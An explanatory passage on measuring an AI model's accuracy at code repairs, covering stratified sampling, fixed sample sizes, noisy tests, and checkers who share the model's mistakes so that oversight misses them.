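A simple random sample gives little information about rare kinds of work. If one repair in ten changes a tax rule, a hundred tests will include only about ten tax repairs. If eight of those ten succeeded, the range for the model's accuracy on tax repairs would be 49 to 94 percent. She could instead draw fifty tax repairs and fifty others. With forty successes among the tax repairs, the range narrows to between 67 and 89 percent. She then has to weight the two results by how common each kind of repair is to get the model's overall accuracy. If 49 of the other fifty worked, the overall accuracy is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 98, or about 96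 percent.

She should also decide the number of tests in advance. If she checks the results every week and stops as soon as the model seems better than she is, she'll sometimes stop during a lucky run, and the range will be too favorable.

### When nobody can establish the right answer

All of this depends on a test that reliably distinguishes correct repairs from incorrect ones. Suppose the test misclassifies 5 percent of correct repairs and 5 percent of incorrect ones. A perfect model would score 95 percent on average, and a model that is right 95 percent of the time would score 90.5 percent. The engineer could allow for this if she knew how often the test was wrong.

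Mistakes that the test shares with the model distort the accuracy estimate more. If the model misreads an ambiguous tax rule, and the person who works out the correct invoices misreads it the same way, the faulty repair passes. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would get a perfect score if the checker missed all its mistakes. Testing more repairs would only make the engineer more certain of the wrong figure. The problem grows as models take on work that their overseers don't fully understand, because the overseers are less likely to catch a plausible mistake.

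She could include some problems whose answers she already knows, such as bugs planted by a colleague. This would give her a fair estimate for problems of that kind. But somebody was able to make and solve those problems, so she would still have to guess how well the model does on harder ones. And if nobody can ever find out the answers, as may be true of last year's outage, she can't learn how often the model is right from any sample of questions, however large.
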